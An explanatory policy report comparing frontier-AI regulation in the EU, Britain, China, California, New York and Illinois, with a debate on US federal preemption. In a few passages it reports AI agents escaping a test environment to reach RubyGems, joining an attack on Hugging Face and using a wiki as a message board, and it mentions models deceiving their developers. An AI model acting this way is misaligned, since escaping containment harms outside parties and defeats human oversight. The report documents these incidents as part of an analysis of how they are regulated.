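The EU's AI Act assigns models and their uses to different regulators. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models such as GPT-6 and Claude. Authorities in the 27 member states supervise most products that companies build on these models. If a Spanish firm used Claude to build software that ranks job applicants, Spanish authorities would oversee the software and the AI Office would oversee Claude.

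The Office also covers systems made by the same company as the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and systems inside the largest online platforms, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). In July 2026 the EU extended this authority through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. According to the European Parliament, the Office now has sole authority even when the model and the system were made by different companies in the same group, though specialist national regulators keep some cases.

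The omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring to December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision, so sharing enforcement among 27 governments evidently contributed to it. The rules for frontier models kept their original date, and the Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

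The Office can put increasing pressure on a developer.

1. It starts with technical talks, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice".
2. It can formally request information. If a company ignores the first request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for not replying, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains.
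3. It can demand access to a model and test it, or have outsiders do so.
4. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. The developer usually gets a chance to offer commitments first, which the Commission can make binding.
5. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that misleading answers and refusing access can also lead to fines.

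By early December the Office had publicly gone no further than the second step. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some covered how developers keep people or AI from stealing their models, how much access outside testers get, and how developers monitor use after release. More than 30 companies got questions about copyright. OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026). In November the Commission asked them for more information, including the number of incidents, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter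 #115* (2026).

The Act also requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay. OpenAI filed a report after its agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. But according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the company did not report an incident in May in which its models escaped a test environment and reached RubyGems, which hosts software packages. Outside researchers published the details in September. A regulator that relies on companies' reports will miss some incidents, so it needs other sources. The Office has opened a whistleblower channel, which may help.

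### Can Brussels regulate a test in California?

The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told Euronews that this meant the Act did not cover the summer's incidents. But the Commission told Soares that developers' duties for a model apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, pointed out that the Act is built around products entering a market, which makes it hard to apply to unreleased models.

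The Commission could reasonably reply that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that at least one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was probably already on sale. But real-world testing normally means a planned trial, and OpenAI did not plan for its agents to reach Hugging Face. A court may have to decide whether the exemption applies.

Even if the Office wins that argument, its strongest power, removing a model from the European market, may not help much, because a model running on a company's servers in Texas could still attack a hospital in Lyon. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin also pointed out that a developer could say it had shut down the model and switched to another. An American regulator could send inspectors into the laboratory, so European enforcement can't fully replace American law.

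The Office is also short of people. It has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units handling compliance and frontier safety have 71 people between them, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. Pour Demain, an advocacy group, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The planned hiring would cover less than half of the gap between 71 and 160.

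The Office does have some expert help. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises it, and by September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Still, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

### Britain and China

Britain has many people testing frontier models but little power to act on what they find. It leaves most AI to regulators such as the Financial Conduct Authority and the medicines agency, which apply existing laws. For frontier models it relies on the AI Security Institute (AISI), which had over 150 staff according to an article in European Business Review. AISI can't demand access to a model, delay its release or fine its developer.

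In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking an international safety pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it had kept its commitments, and no British regulator had the authority to decide whether it had.

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. It won the election, but Parliament has not passed such a law. Ministers delayed a bill in 2025, reportedly to align with the Trump administration.

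China requires something close to approval before launch. A company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, usually through a provincial office, to offer the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. The administration issued the rules in 2023 with six other bodies, including the industry and public security ministries. The accompanying standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of them. Much of the testing concerns political content. The administration had registered 346 services by March 2025, so a government can process hundreds of launches this way. But the rules exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public.

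### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also handles wildfires and earthquakes. Large developers also send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties.

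California's law defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer can count without an injury if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into another company's systems and hurt nobody might never appear in the state's reports.

The attorney general may also struggle to prove a violation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. When a state enforces rules that companies wrote for themselves, the companies can benefit from vague wording.

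New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Large developers must register with the office, and The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that registration had opened. The office can make rules and will publish annual reports, while the attorney general brings cases in court.

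Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, which no other state requires. Because the audited companies and models serve the whole country, people outside Illinois could benefit too.

| | Who receives incident reports | Deadline | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
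| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The largest European fine for a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. A company that would lose hundreds of millions of dollars by delaying a model could treat the American fines as a minor expense. New York's shorter deadline is probably more useful than its higher fine for repeat violations, because other companies can use an early warning to check their own systems.

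### The dispute over preemption

Congress can override state laws, which is called preemption. A federal law could set a ceiling, so that no state could demand more, or a floor, so that states could go further. If the federal law required incident reports within 72 hours, New York could require them within 24 hours under a floor but not under a ceiling.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump tried to limit these laws by executive order. He called for a single, minimally burdensome national standard. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too onerous. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. Under the order, the administration would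 ask Congress for a national law, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

Federal bills published in November 2026 would let states keep laws stronger than the federal one. The draft that senators have discussed with the AI companies would override state AI laws. Timing also matters, because if Congress overrode state laws before the new federal regulator had staff and rules, the country could lose its state regulators with nothing ready to replace them.

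### The case for one regulator

Londono argues from the history of earlier digital technologies that a patchwork of state rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating. If every extra set of rules cost a developer, say, $5 million a year in lawyers, reports and staff time, ten sets would cost $50 million, or about 1.5% of annual AI spending for a developer at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's top tier. The largest companies could easily afford this, but it would be a much bigger burden for a newcomer. California and New York limit that burden by applying their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

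Different duties don't always conflict. A developer can meet both California's and New York's deadlines by reporting every incident to both states within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. A conflict arises when one government requires what another forbids. If the June 2026 ban on foreigners using two Anthropic models had still been in force in August, and the AI Office had demanded access for its European testers, Anthropic could not have complied with both. Congress can't resolve that kind of conflict by preempting state law, because that requires an agreement with Europe.

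The shortage of experts is a stronger argument for a single regulator. Even the AI Office has trouble finding enough people who can test a frontier model, and fifty states could not each hire a good team. This hasn't been a serious problem so far, because state laws mostly require disclosure. It would become one if several states began testing or approving models themselves.

There is also a democratic objection to state regulation. A rule about how a developer trains a model in San Francisco affects everyone who uses that model. If California banned a release, people in Texas might lose the model without having voted for anyone involved in the decision, whereas Congress represents both states.

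### The case for several

States can try rules before the whole country adopts them. California required developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and the July FRONTIER Act would apply a similar duty nationally. Illinois could now show whether annual audits find anything useful. But states learn little from one another if they all pass the same law, and New York's act became a much less useful test when the state amended it to resemble California's.

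Having several regulators also gives some protection if one fails or is captured. Most other countries grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the United States did, and Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market after other countries had allowed it. If a Commerce Secretary ignored an auditor's warning about a model, California's attorney general could still sue the developer for any breach of its published framework.

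American mortgage regulation shows more directly that federal preemption can remove a protection that was working. In 2004 the federal regulator of national banks exempted them from state laws against predatory lending. The economists Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar found that these banks then made more loans with risky features in states that had such laws. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a state can protect its own borrowers without changing loans elsewhere, while a change to a frontier model usually reaches everyone.

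If every regulator can block a model, adding regulators stops more dangerous models but also more sound ones. Suppose five regulators review each release independently, and each has a 50% chance of noticing a dangerous flaw and a 5% chance of blocking a sound model. Together they would catch about 97% of the flawed models but also block about 23% of the sound ones. The first figure is probably too high, since all five might rely on the same company documents and miss the same flaw. Governments can get much of the benefit while blocking fewer sound models by giving many regulators the information but only one or two the power to stop a release.

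Sharing information between countries would also help, because an agent can attack a company on another continent. Finland and Norway have led a proposal for an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries have signed the proposal, and the EU supports it. President Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax", so the United States looks unlikely to take part before 2029 unless he changes his mind.

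### A compromise, and how to test it

Congress compromised on car emissions. Under the Clean Air Act, California can set stricter standards than the federal ones if the Environmental Protection Agency grants a waiver, and other states can adopt California's standards but not write their own. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of rules. The arrangement depends on politics, though, and in 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked several of California's waivers.

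SB 53 already contains a milder version, which lets California accept a federal law or standard in place of its own incident-reporting rules if the federal one is at least as strict. Developers then follow the federal rule, and California can still sue those that don't. Congress could encourage this by creating a single reporting form and having each report sent to every state with a frontier-AI law.

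The best evidence for keeping state regulators would be serious incidents or broken promises that they discovered and the federal regulator missed. The RubyGems case is a warning, because outside researchers, not a regulator, made it public. Additional regulators would add little protection if they mostly received copies of the same reports.

Evidence for preemption would include itemised compliance costs, examples of duties that a company could not meet at the same time, and delayed releases. Meta launched its AI assistant in the United States in September 2023 but did not bring it to the EU until March 2025, after a dispute with privacy regulators. If strict state rules similarly delayed valuable models without revealing new dangers, the case for a federal ceiling would be much stronger.

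In 2027 Congress could set federal minimum standards and leave stronger state laws in place for three years, to gather evidence before it settles the question. Meanwhile, the Government Accountability Office could count the problems that only state regulators found, check companies' claims about costs and compare the Illinois audits with federal ones. Three years would cover only two rounds of those audits, but many more model releases and incident reports.
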